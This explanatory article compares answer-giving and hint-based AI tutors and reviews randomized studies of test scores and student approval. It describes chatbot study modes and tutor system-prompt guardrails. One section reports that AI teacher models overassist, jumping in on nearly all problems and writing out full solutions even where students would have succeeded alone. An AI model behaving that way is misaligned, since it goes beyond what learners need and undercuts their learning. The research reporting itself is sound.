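# AI Tutors That Give Answers and AI Tutors That Give Hints: User Approval and Later Test Scores

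## The two tutor designs and how they are judged

An AI tutor is a computer program that helps a person learn a subject through conversation. Most AI tutors now run on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A model that can explain an algebra problem can usually solve it too, so a tutor's designers must decide how much of the solution to show the learner, and when. An *answer-giving assistant* supplies the full solution when the learner asks for it. A *hint-based tutor* gives partial help and withholds the final answer, at least at first. *Socratic tutoring* is hint-based tutoring that mainly uses questions to lead the learner to the answer.

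Researchers judge the two designs by how well learners later score without the AI, and by how learners rate the tool, whether they choose it and whether they keep using it. These measures may favor different designs, because a tool that quickly finishes the homework is easy to like but may teach very little.

### One equation, two replies

Suppose a student has to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 and types the equation into a chat window.

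An answer-giving assistant solves the equation in one reply. It multiplies out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 2x + 5, subtracts 2x from both sides, adds 12 to both sides and states that x = 17. A good reply also explains each line and checks the result (both sides equal 39). The student can study the explanation, or copy the last line and paste in the next equation.

A hint-based tutor first asks what the student has tried. The student types 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 and, below it, x = 9. The tutor could point out the mistake, but it gives a smaller hint and suggests putting 9 back into the original equation. The left side comes to 15 and the right side to 23, so the student knows there is a mistake but not where it is. The tutor then asks what the 3 in front of the bracket multiplies. The student sees that it multiplies the 4 as well, rewrites the line and gets x = 17. The tutor confirms the answer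 and perhaps offers 5(x − 2) = 3x + 4 to check that the student can now expand a bracket correctly.

This conversation took several exchanges instead of one, and the student did nearly all of the algebra. It also revealed a specific misunderstanding about brackets, which the first conversation missed because the student showed no work. Hint-based tutors differ a great deal in how they respond when a student answers the opening question with "just tell me."

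### How guardrails work

A *guardrail* is an instruction or software rule that stops a tutor from giving away the solution. Tutors need one because language models tend to help too much without it. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, measured this in a simulated lesson. A small language model played the student and worked through 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. A larger model played the teacher, read the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time, and could step in once per problem. The four teacher models tested stepped in on 90% of the problems, on average after less than a fifth of the reasoning. Two of them stepped in on at least 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. When 50 people played the teacher on some of the brain teasers, they stepped in later and less often than the models, and they tended to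 write a targeted hint where the models wrote out the whole solution.

The most common guardrail is a system prompt, which is text the developer places before the conversation. In a hint-based tutor, it typically instructs the model to ask for the learner's work first, give only as much help as the learner needs to continue, and never give the full solution. Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025) reproduces a prompt that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, supplies when a student sets up a learning project for a Calculus II course. It calls for leading questions and for "gentle nudges" when the student is on the wrong track, and it includes the rule "Do not solve homework problems directly." The prompt is less strict overall than that rule suggests, because it also calls for a balance between Socratic dialogue and direct instruction and lets Claude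 produce flashcards, study guides and outlines on request.

A prompt is quick to write and easy to revise, but a model may follow it inconsistently. When Teo and colleagues told their teacher models to intervene only if truly necessary, the results were much the same. A prompt also doesn't guarantee correct mathematics. A tutor that has worked out the wrong answer will steer the learner away from the right one, though this was a bigger worry with the models of 2023 than it is now. Some developers therefore store the correct solution with each exercise, as researchers did for the tutor in a Turkish high-school experiment. The model can then check the learner's work against the stored solution instead of solving the problem itself. This method works only for exercises that someone has prepared in advance.

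Developers can also have the tutor reveal the answer after a set number of attempts or hints. A student who never learned that the number before a bracket multiplies everything inside it could stay stuck despite the hints above, and this limit helps that student. But an impatient student who discovers that three wrong guesses unlock the answer can enter them without trying the problem. Counting only attempts that show real work would prevent this, but the software would then have to judge whether an attempt qualifies.

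### Study modes in late 2026

Many learners never use a purpose-built tutor and turn to a general chatbot instead. The largest, ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* (October 2026). By default, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Claude give most adults answers rather than hints. Each also has a *study mode*, a setting that makes the chatbot act as a hint-based tutor. Users can usually switch it off.

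OpenAI released its version, study mode, in July 2025. According to *Introducing study mode* (2025), it ran on system instructions that OpenAI had written with teachers and scientists. OpenAI chose this method because it could revise the instructions quickly as students responded. It accepted that this would cause "some inconsistent behavior" and planned to train the behavior it wanted into its main models later. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reported that, at launch, students who asked outright for the answer were reminded that working it out alone is a better way to learn.

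OpenAI now describes the rule less strictly. Its help page as of November 2026, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, warns that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer and advises users to ask for hints or a quiz instead. Learners are therefore partly responsible for enforcing the guardrail. They turn the mode on by typing "@study" and clicking, and on a desktop computer they can remove it by pressing Backspace once.

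OpenAI has started to steer younger users toward study mode. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT, launched in August 2026, for users who give an age between 13 and 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI places these users in it automatically. If a teenager appears to be taking a shortcut through an assignment, ChatGPT shows a reminder about study mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set Study Hours, during which new conversations start in study mode. Administrators of some university and school workspaces can require the mode. But Study Hours don't affect existing conversations, and neither Study Hours nor an administrator's requirement applies to conversations in Projects or in GPTs, the customized versions of ChatGPT.

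Google added Guided Learning to Gemini in August 2025. Google's *How Gemini's Guided Learning can help you study more effectively* attributes the mode to LearnLM, a family of models that the company fine-tuned, or trained further, for learning. So part of the guardrail is in the model itself, whereas OpenAI began with a prompt. In *Guided Learning in Gemini*, Heymans (2025) compares two replies to the same physics homework problem. Ordinary Gemini presents the information at once, while Guided Learning starts with a step-by-step breakdown. According to Google's *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*, users have to click "Guided Learning" before entering their question to get the second kind of reply.

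In November 2026 Google began adding Guided Learning to Google Search and to Google Classroom, its platform for schoolwork, as Phillips (2026) announced in *Designing responsible AI for learning*. Rojas (2026), in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*, reported that the Classroom version goes to schools that have already enabled Gemini and that the Search version starts as a pilot in selected American schools. According to Rojas, Google also plans to switch off Gemini and its other AI tools for school-age accounts in early 2027 until an administrator turns them on. That setting controls whether pupils can use the AI, not whether it gives them answers or hints.

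Anthropic's study mode takes the most effort to turn on. Claude used to offer a "Learning" style in a menu, next to styles such as "Concise" and "Formal." In 2026, Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announced the end of that menu. Learning is now a skill, an add-on that users have to find in a directory, install, and activate in a conversation. Students can also work in a learning project with a prompt like the Calculus II one. Salman, an engineering student at Northeastern, recommends Learning Mode in his guide *Using Claude Learning Mode to Study* because it guides students with questions, while ordinary AI chats give them a response.

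All of these modes fall between an unrestricted chatbot and a locked tutor. A general chatbot gets problems that its maker didn't foresee, so the maker can't store a checked solution to each one. A user who gets tired of questions can also usually leave the mode or open another chatbot. Studying these modes in ordinary life therefore tests both the design and learners' willingness to leave it switched on, while an experiment in which students can't leave the hint-based tutor tests only the design.

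### Why less help might teach more

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who had long worked on computer tutors for school mathematics, described the problem in 2007 as the *assistance dilemma*. Too much help removes practice, because the tutor takes the step the learner needed to take, while too little leaves the learner stuck, repeating an error or giving up. It is a dilemma because the right amount depends on the learner. A student who has never seen anyone multiply out a bracket may gain most from a complete worked solution, since hints about an unfamiliar rule would leave them guessing, but one who learned the rule last week may gain more from having to recall it.

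The psychologist Robert Bjork's idea of *desirable difficulty*, from the 1990s, is a reason to lean toward less help. It holds that some conditions that make practice slower and more error-prone also make the learning last longer. Teo and colleagues, reviewing this line of work, add that effort can improve transfer, the use of what one has learned on a new kind of problem. For example, recalling a chapter with the book shut is harder than rereading it and leaves more gaps, but it exercises what an exam will demand. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can get past it, so Bjork's idea doesn't support a tutor that simply refuses to help.

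These two ideas imply a tradeoff. An assistant that gives answers removes the difficulty along with the errors, so practice goes well and the learner is pleased with the tool. Any harm to learning shows up later, on a test, after the learner has formed an opinion. But this prediction rests on the assumption that learners take the answer and move on. A learner who reads a full solution closely and then solves the next equation unaided has also practiced, and hints may annoy some learners enough that they stop practicing.

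### Testing learners after the AI has gone

To find out which of these effects is larger, researchers use a *withdrawal design*, in which they give some learners AI help, take it away, and then compare everyone on an *unassisted test*. In a full version, they randomly assign each student to practice with an answer-giving assistant, a hint-based tutor, or no AI. Without random assignment, keener students might choose the hint-based tutor and score better simply because they are keener.

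Researchers need the scores of students without AI to tell whether each tutor helped or harmed learning, because comparing the two tutors only shows which group did better. For example, the hint group might average 60 points on the test and the answer group 50. If the students without AI average 50, the hints raised scores and the answers had no effect. If they average 60, the hints had no effect and the answers lowered scores.

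The *assisted practice score* is how well learners do on exercises while the AI is available. It measures the learner and the AI together, so it can't replace the test. A student who copies x = 17 gets the mark even without understanding the bracket, and a class that copies every answer from a chatbot that makes no mistakes scores 100%. Ranking the two designs by practice score may even put them in the wrong order, because learners using a hint-based tutor can still make mistakes.

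Teo and colleagues measured these two kinds of success separately in their simulation. When a teacher model helped, the student's answer went from wrong to right 25.5% of the time and from right to wrong 5.4% of the time, a net gain of about 20 percentage points on that problem. The help did not reliably improve results on new problems that required the same skill. The student was a language model that could still read the earlier exchange, so the result is better evidence about the help, which was closely tied to one problem, than about how people learn.

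The timing of the test also matters, because desirable difficulty is a claim about lasting learning, and a student may remember a solution a few minutes after practice but forget it within a month. Tests also differ in length and marking, so researchers often express score differences in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. On a test with an SD of 15 points, a lead of 3 points is 0.2 SD.

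### Ratings, choices and continued use

*Approval* here means any sign that users like a tool. Studies collect such signs in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

The simplest measure of approval is a rating by people who used only one tool. Each group fills in a questionnaire after practice, and the researchers compare the averages. If the groups were formed at random, a clear difference shows that one tool was more satisfying to use. It doesn't show which tool people would choose, because nobody tried both, and a student might give either one four stars out of five if it were the only one they had used. Ratings also mix easily with *perceived learning*, which is how much learners believe they have learned. OpenAI's launch announcement for study mode quotes a college student who, after three hours on a difficult topic, "finally understood it well enough to feel confident."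 The student may well be right, but the quote is evidence of confidence and comes with no test score.

When people see both tools and choose between them, they make the comparison that ratings of a single tool lack. It then doesn't matter that some people rate everything highly. The choice still depends on when the researcher asks and what the question is about. A student may choose one tool for tonight's homework and another when preparing for an exam, and may choose differently after seeing the exam result.

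Continued use shows what people do over weeks or months without relying on their answers to questions. It is the hardest of these measures to fake, but people can misread it more easily than the others because use depends on access as well as on liking. A teenager whose parents have set Study Hours counts as a user of study mode without having chosen it, and a Claude user who would enjoy the Learning skill may never find it in the directory. Usage records are most informative when both designs are equally easy to reach.

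The distinctions also matter for how companies build chatbots. *Preference training* adjusts a model to produce more of the replies that people prefer when they compare or rate them. People can judge a reply as soon as they have read it, long before any unassisted test. For the equation above, they would be comparing a finished, correct solution with a question about what the student had tried.

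## The high-school mathematics experiment with both designs

In the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared an answer-giving assistant, a hint-based tutor and practice without AI in about fifty mathematics classes at a high school in Turkey. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), they reported that students who had practiced with the answer-giving assistant scored 17% lower on an unassisted test than students who had practiced without AI. Students who had used the hint-based tutor scored about the same as those without AI. Students' opinions of the tools did not fit the expected tradeoff between being liked and being useful.

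The article appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Bastani and colleagues' July 2024 working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, contains the prompts, regressions and survey results. The researchers later added "without guardrails" to the title, which limits the claim of harm to the answer-giving assistant.

### Four lessons and three groups

Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9, 10 and 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher first reviewed a topic the class had already studied and solved examples on the board. Students then practiced on a set of exercises, and this was the only part of the session that differed between the groups. Finally, students took a closed-book test without laptops.

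Two of the groups practiced with a chat program that ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The researchers called the answer-giving version GPT Base and the hint-based version GPT Tutor. The third group had only textbooks and course notes. A teacher and a staff member watched the classes that used laptops to make sure nobody opened another website, so a student who got tired of GPT Tutor's hints couldn't switch to ChatGPT.

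Each test problem required the same concept as one of the practice exercises. In one 10th-grade session, for example, students practiced working out how many ways 12 people can form three teams of four. Finding the answer, 5,775, involves dividing by 6 because the teams are unnamed and their order doesn't matter. On the test, they had to find how many ways 15 people can form three teams of five called A, B and C. Because these teams have names, the division by 6 no longer applies. Students could work this out if they understood the reason for dividing, but having copied 5,775 from a screen would have helped them little.

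The practice and the test both counted toward students' final grades. This gave students a reason to take the test seriously, but also to get the practice answers in whatever way was quickest.

The school had already placed students in classes at random, apart from some honors classes that the researchers left out of their main analysis. The researchers then assigned each class to one of the three groups for all four sessions. They had only 52 laptops, enough for two classes at a time, so they used an optimization program to fit the assignment to the timetable and keep the groups similar. The main sample had 242 students with GPT Base, 277 with GPT Tutor and 320 without AI. The groups had almost identical grades from the year before. Graders from outside the school marked the papers so that teachers' expectations of their own students couldn't affect the scores.

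### Two prompts for the same exercise

The two programs looked the same to students, and only their hidden prompts differed. GPT Base's prompt contained the exercise, an instruction to tutor the student through it, and the line "Please follow the student's instructions carefully." As a result, a student who asked for the answer usually got one.

GPT Tutor's prompt was much longer. It contained the usual rules for a hint-based tutor and an instruction to ignore requests to drop them. A hint could include the next step if the student needed it. The prompt also required the model to tell students whether their answer was correct, so they could check a guess, which students with only a textbook and notes could not easily do.

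Teachers supplied the rest of the prompt, which was specific to each exercise. One 11th-grade exercise asked for the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The prompt gave the solution, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps to reach it. If the student hadn't started, the model was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the student thought the slope was 2, probably from reading off the number in front of x, the model was to warn them that the equation wasn't in the right form for that and that the slope was 2/3.

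GPT Base's prompt did not include the solution or notes on common mistakes, so the two programs differed both in whether they withheld the answer and in whether they were given a correct one.

### Scores with the AI and without it

The researchers compared the groups with a regression that adjusted for students' previous grades and for differences between sessions, grade levels, teachers and graders. The table gives the results as points out of 100. Each AI group's score is the no-AI average plus the estimated effect of that group's tool.

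| Group | Practice score | Unassisted test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The published percentages are these effects divided by the no-AI average. During practice, GPT Base raised scores by 13.7 points (48%) over the no-AI average of 28.4, and GPT Tutor raised them by 36.1 points (127%). On the test, students who had used GPT Base scored 5.4 points (17%) below the no-AI average of 32.1. Students who had used GPT Tutor scored 0.4 points (about 1%) below it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

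The 17% loss equals only 5.4 points because students without AI earned less than a third of the marks. The test was hard and included questions from Turkey's university entrance exam. The loss is about 0.2 standard deviations.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. The regression's margin of error runs from about 1 point to about 10. The preregistered analysis, which compared group averages without the adjustments, found a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%. Adding the honors classes, the students who had skipped the background survey, or more information about students' homes and study habits gave estimates from 4.1 to 6.9 points. All of these analyses found a loss, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the 17% figure.

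Hints prevented this loss, but students with GPT Tutor did no better on the test than students with a textbook and notes, even though their practice scores were more than double. The margin of error runs from about 3 points below the no-AI average to about 2 points above it, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one. Based on these test scores, a school would have no reason to buy laptops for GPT Tutor instead of using ordinary practice.

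News coverage sometimes blurred the difference between the two tools. KQED's headline, *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, fits GPT Base but not GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model. In the article, KQED reported that students with the hint-based version had matched the test scores of those who practiced on their own.

Students without AI scored far below both other groups in practice but tied for the highest scores on the test. GPT Base raised practice scores by about 18 points for students with below-median grades and by about 10 points for stronger students. Both tools narrowed the spread of practice scores within a class, but not the spread of test scores. The researchers found no clear sign that the harm from GPT Base depended on students' earlier grades, whether they had a private tutor, or how long they studied at home.

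The few problems in the classrooms don't explain the results. In five class sessions, students assigned an AI tool practiced without one, for example because the laptops arrived late. The researchers counted these students in their assigned groups, and leaving them out barely changed the estimates. Absences were also similar across the groups.

### Copied answers

GPT Base made many mistakes, so it might have lowered test scores by teaching students the wrong methods. Or students might have copied its answers and missed the practice they needed.

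To find out which was more likely, Bastani and colleagues first measured how often GPT Base was wrong. They asked it "What is the answer?", the most common message from students, ten times for each of the 57 practice exercises. It gave the right answer only 51% of the time, used a faulty method 42% of the time, and used the right method but made an arithmetic error 8% of the time (percentages are rounded).

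They then looked at whether these mistakes carried over to the test. If GPT Base had taught students faulty methods, students should have done especially badly on test problems whose partner exercise it tended to get wrong. When the rate of faulty methods on a practice exercise was 10 percentage points higher, GPT Base users scored about 4.5 points lower on that exercise. On the partner problem in the test, they scored only 0.3 points lower, which could easily be chance. Arithmetic slips had a somewhat larger effect on the test, about 1 point, but the evidence for it is weak.

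The arithmetic slips in the solutions are also evidence of copying. High-school students know arithmetic better than they know combinations or functions, so a student who read a solution attentively should have caught more slips than faulty methods. But slips lowered practice scores by about as much as faulty methods did. The simplest explanation is that many students weren't reading the solutions. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, as saying that students tend to use standard AI tools "as an answer machine."

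The chat records fit this account. Depending on the session, between 49% and 68% of students' first messages to GPT Base about an exercise were either requests for the answer or the text of the exercise pasted in without comment. Requests for help solving the problem never made up more than 15%.

Students with GPT Tutor began in a similar way but changed over time. In the first session, 31% of their first messages were pasted exercises. By the fourth session this had fallen to 13%, and attempted answers were the most common first message, at 24%. Another 22% were stock requests for help working out a solution. Presumably students had learned that asking for the answer didn't work.

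Students using GPT Tutor exchanged more messages per exercise than those using GPT Base, and their number of messages per exercise grew from session to session. They spent about two minutes longer in the chat than the GPT Base average of 15.5 minutes. The researchers called a student's conversation in a session "non-superficial" if the student never simply pasted an exercise or asked for the answer. Few conversations with GPT Base met this standard, but a much larger share of those with GPT Tutor did.

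These records show clearly how students used GPT Base, but they are weaker evidence that students with GPT Tutor were thinking harder. Students could get a solution from GPT Base with one message, while a hint-based tutor takes several messages to be useful, so the message counts would differ even if students put in the same effort. An attempted answer could also be a guess. GPT Tutor had to confirm correct guesses, so a student could keep guessing until they got it right. This might partly explain why practice scores more than doubled while test scores stayed the same, but the message categories don't separate worked answers from guesses.

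### What students thought of the tools

After each test, students answered a short survey. They hadn't seen their marks, so their answers reflect how the session had felt.

There is no sign that GPT Base was more popular than GPT Tutor, though it should have been if students like tools that make work easy. Students with GPT Tutor rated the practice period as more useful preparation for the test than students without AI did. Students with GPT Base rated it only slightly higher than the no-AI group did, and the difference could be due to chance.

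Students also said how many minutes of the test they would give up in exchange for the AI's help with it. Compared with students without AI, who answered the same question about ChatGPT, students with GPT Base would give up about 2.2 minutes more, and students with GPT Tutor about 3.7 minutes more. (The 2.2 figure is from the working paper's regression; its text gives about 2.5.) Students chose from five-minute ranges, so these are averages of rough answers.

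The survey contradicts the prediction that students would clearly favor the tool that gave them answers, but it doesn't quite establish that they preferred GPT Tutor. Each figure compares one tool with no AI, and the 1.5-minute difference between the tools is small enough to be due to chance. The question was also about help during a test, when students may value a tool they would find tedious for homework.

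GPT Base's mistakes are one plausible reason for this. When students asked it for the answer, it was wrong about half the time. Practice counted toward grades, and students with GPT Tutor scored over 20 points higher on it than students with GPT Base. The survey therefore measured how much students liked an assistant that gave unreliable answers, and a reliable one might have been far more popular.

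Students also judged their own performance poorly, a problem other research on learning has found. Those who had used GPT Base rated their learning and test performance about as highly as students without AI rated theirs, but they scored 17% lower. Students with GPT Tutor rated their test performance higher than the no-AI group did, although their scores were no better. Students had little to compare themselves with, because everyone in their class had used the same tool.

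A company with only these survey answers would probably have picked GPT Tutor over GPT Base, and the test scores support that choice. But it wouldn't have known that GPT Base was doing harm, and it would have had good reason to believe that GPT Tutor was raising test scores.

### Would the results be the same with a newer model?

The experiment can't show how much of the difference between the tools came from withholding answers, because GPT Tutor's advantage could have come from its hints, its correct solutions, or its notes on common mistakes. To isolate the effect of withholding answers, the researchers would have needed an assistant that had the correct solutions and gave them to anyone who asked, and perhaps also a hint-based tutor without the teachers' material. Bastani and colleagues cite the gap in practice scores as evidence of the value of the teachers' material.

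Their analysis of GPT Base's mistakes does help to separate these explanations. By the same regression's estimate, GPT Base would have raised practice scores by 36.2 points on exercises where it made no mistakes, slightly more than the 33.7 points for GPT Tutor. GPT Base's mistakes can therefore account for the whole gap in practice scores between the two tools.

GPT Base's mistakes explain less of the gap on the test. If it had made none, its students would still have scored an estimated 3.5 points below the no-AI group, about two thirds of the original loss. The corresponding estimate for GPT Tutor is 2.9 points above the no-AI group. The GPT Base estimate suggests that correct answers would still have done some harm, but neither estimate is precise enough to rule out a difference of zero. The estimates also don't separate the effect of the hints from that of the teachers' notes.

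Of the experiment's limitations, the model's accuracy has changed most. Newer models rarely make mistakes on high-school exercises like these, so an answer-giving assistant no longer needs a stored solution to be reliable. If the researchers repeated the experiment today, students with GPT Base would probably get practice scores at least as high as students with GPT Tutor, and with less work. Students might then like GPT Base as much as GPT Tutor, or more, so the approval results are the part of the experiment most likely to be out of date.

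The harm to learning is less likely to disappear, because students who copy a correct answer miss the same practice as students who copy a wrong one. A reliable assistant may encourage copying, since students have less reason to check its work. It would also help the students who read its explanations.

Newer models might also give better hints. Sungu told Dolan that GPT Tutor was "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering," so other hint-based tutors might raise test scores even though GPT Tutor didn't.

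The experiment also had limits unrelated to the model, since no student chose between the two tools and the test came directly after practice. A test a month later might have shown that the loss from GPT Base had faded or that a benefit from the hints had appeared. Sungu later worked on a trial with a delayed test, described in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues.

All the students also attended the same school, where about three quarters had two parents with college degrees and more than 60% had a private tutor. They used the tools for only a few hours in total, and chatbots were still new to most people at the time. Students who have since spent years using chatbots may be better at learning from them, or quicker to ask for the answer.

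## Other randomized comparisons of answers, explanations and hints

The Turkish experiment left open how an accurate answer-giving assistant would affect students' test scores and what students would think of it. Four newer experiments, with university students and adults recruited online, help answer both questions. Two of the four teams gave the model correct solutions. In one experiment, people rated Socratic tutoring above written explanations, but in two others students rated the more direct tool higher.

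### Correct answers on request

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments in which they gave people an assistant with no guardrail and then removed it. The experiments included 1,222 American adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

In the first experiment, everyone practiced on 12 fraction problems, which started with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and built up to several steps. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the problem and its solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The other group worked alone. In both groups, anyone who submitted a wrong answer then saw the correct solution. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone did three more problems unaided. (The AI group knew that the assistant would be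 missing for some problems, but not for which ones.)

The second experiment repeated this with a short pretest, and the third used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college admission test. The table shows how people did on the three unassisted problems at the end.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
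| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had practiced with AI solved fewer problems than people who had practiced without it. The differences were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. In the fraction experiments, the assistant had the right solutions, so wrong answers from the assistant can't explain the difference there.

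The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions. In the first, the researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, to keep only those who could handle basic fractions. Someone who was bad at fractions would fail this check when working alone but could pass it by copying from GPT-5. This check and an attention check cut the AI group from 191 people to 185 and the no-AI group from 163 to 120, so the remaining no-AI group was probably better at fractions to begin with. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues used the pretest for this check, before anyone had seen the AI. They also gave the no-AI group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the test, so that both groups lost a source of help. The loss fell to 0.20 SD, about the same as the loss from GPT Base in Turkey.

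Liu and colleagues also argue that AI help makes people less persistent. Pay didn't depend on correct answers and wrong answers carried no penalty, so they treat skipping a problem as a decision not to try. The AI group skipped more often in every experiment, but the difference in the second and largest experiment could easily be due to chance. The evidence for lower persistence is therefore weaker than the evidence for lower scores.

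The tests were also very short and came right after practice. One of the three fraction problems on the test, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared in practice. People who had worked it out themselves a few minutes earlier had an advantage on it, which is a real but narrow benefit of practice.

### Answer-seekers and hint-seekers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had mainly used the assistant. 61% said they had used it to get answers directly, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% hadn't used it. Those who got answers directly solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the no-AI group. Asking for answers seems to have caused all of the AI group's shortfall, and asking for hints seems to have done no harm.

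But people chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed before practice began. Their similar pretest scores are some reassurance, but the pretest had only three easy problems and couldn't measure how much effort people intended to make. Someone who wants to collect a fixed fee quickly may ask for answers during practice and also try less hard on the test.

The scores of the people who never used the assistant are a good reason to suspect such differences. These people practiced without AI help, much as the no-AI group did, but they solved 89% of the test problems, 12 percentage points more than that group. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to teach people more about fractions than not having one. The people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated, and the pretest missed this. If so, it could also have missed differences between answer-seekers and hint-seekers.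 Liu and colleagues say that the comparison of answer-seekers with hint-seekers isn't necessarily causal, and they leave open whether a Socratic tutor would avoid the harm.

Their main results concern scores and skipped problems, not opinions of the assistant, but how participants used it is weak evidence of approval. The instructions said they could ask for "hints, answers, or solutions," and most asked for answers. Participants had no exam to prepare for and earned nothing extra by learning, so students with more at stake might choose differently.

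### Students who preferred the more direct tool

Patrick Bassner and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich randomly chose which students got hints from Iris, a tutor built into the platform where the university's students submit programming exercises. According to the university's *An AI-driven virtual tutor for computer science education*, Iris can read the exercise and the student's code, so students don't have to paste them in. It starts with subtle hints about particular lines and can move on to guiding questions, then general advice on strategy, and finally an example of a similar pattern. The software checks each reply for leaked solutions before the student sees it.

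*The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (Technical University of Munich, 2026) compares three groups of students in an introductory course. The students had 90 minutes to write a program that splits a long addition among several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. One group used Iris, another used ChatGPT, which could supply complete answers, and a third had only ordinary web resources. The table gives the main averages from the university's *Study Results*.

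| Measure | ChatGPT | Iris | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise score | 71.8% | 57.5% | 29.9% |
| Frustration | 3.13 | 3.21 | 4.09 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 2.64 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Tool was easy to use | 4.36 | 3.97 | – |
| Feedback was helpful | 3.98 | 3.54 | – |
| Tool helped resolve problems in the exercise | 4.08 | 3.49 | – |

Both tools raised exercise scores a great deal, ChatGPT more than Iris. All three groups improved on the knowledge test from before the exercise to after it, and they did not differ significantly on that test or on a test of how well students understood code. So there was no sign that ChatGPT harmed learning or that Iris improved it. But with about 90 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a loss of 0.2 SD, the size that Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment.

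The results also call for caution because the researchers used quality filters that cut the sample from 452 students to 275. The final groups were similar in size (91 with Iris, 88 with ChatGPT and 96 without AI), which makes a large imbalance less likely. But the filters could still have removed different kinds of students from different groups, as filters did in Liu and colleagues' first experiment.

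Students found ChatGPT easier to use than Iris, even though Iris could already see their code. They also rated ChatGPT's feedback as more helpful. The biggest gap, 0.63 SD, was on whether the tool had helped them resolve problems in the exercise. However, ratings of general helpfulness didn't differ significantly, and the two tools reduced frustration by about the same amount.

The study doesn't clearly show that Iris motivated students more than ChatGPT did, because the 0.25 SD difference between them could easily have been chance. The university states in its summaries that only Iris increased motivation, because students with Iris reported higher intrinsic motivation than students without AI, while the difference between ChatGPT and no AI wasn't quite significant.

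Students with ChatGPT scored 14 points higher on the exercise than students with Iris, and the test found no difference in how much the two groups learned. Bassner and colleagues call ChatGPT's appeal a "comfort trap" because students preferred a tool that made the work easier without teaching them more. The Technical University of Munich's 2026 summary says that the feeling of smooth progress hides "less learning," which the test results don't support. A student who preferred ChatGPT gave up nothing that the researchers measured, so the case for Iris depends on later benefits. The university's *Pedagogical Design* says that Iris deliberately trades short-term efficiency for long-term learning. The experiment measured the short-term loss but included no later test to look for the benefit.

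An earlier experiment by Bassner's group had the same three conditions but only 33 students, who programmed a method of rearranging text that is used in data compression. The Technical University of Munich (2025) described "an encouraging uptick" in learning scores with Iris, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant. In interviews, some students wanted more explicit hints from Iris, while others liked how little it gave away. Students also said that when time was short they cared more about efficiency than about learning, which may help explain ChatGPT's better ratings in the 90-minute exercise.

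### Questions compared with help in asking them

Students also preferred the more direct tool in an experiment at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, although neither tutor simply gave answers on request. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each volunteer from a graduate mobile robotics course to one of two tutors that ran on GPT-5 and could draw on the course materials.

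The Socratic tutor answered questions with more questions and didn't give direct solutions. If a prompt was vague or just asked for a solution, the prompt-refining tutor explained what was wrong and offered two better versions. The student could pick one or rewrite the original, and the tutor answered once the prompt was good enough. A student could therefore get a direct reply with one extra click. In the last lab session, students pasted in 17 of the 35 suggested prompts unchanged.

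Students used their tutor in three lab sessions over six weeks, with 75 minutes of programming in each and a test before and after. In the first session, students with the Socratic tutor did about 0.8 SD worse on the programming tasks. This difference had disappeared by the second session, and Brender and colleagues suggest that students needed time to get used to the tutor.

The first two sessions showed no difference in learning. In the third, which 66 students attended, the Socratic group improved by 0.72 SD more than the other group between the two tests. The margin of error is wide, from 0.14 to 1.30 SD.

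The Socratic group had scored about 0.52 SD lower on the test before the third session, so its greater improvement left it only about 0.2 SD ahead afterward. Some of the improvement may be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of a group with unusually low scores on one test to score closer to average on the next. On both tests, students put the steps of an algorithm in order, but on the first they also explained an algorithm in their own words, while on the second they also answered multiple-choice questions. The experiment also had no group without AI.

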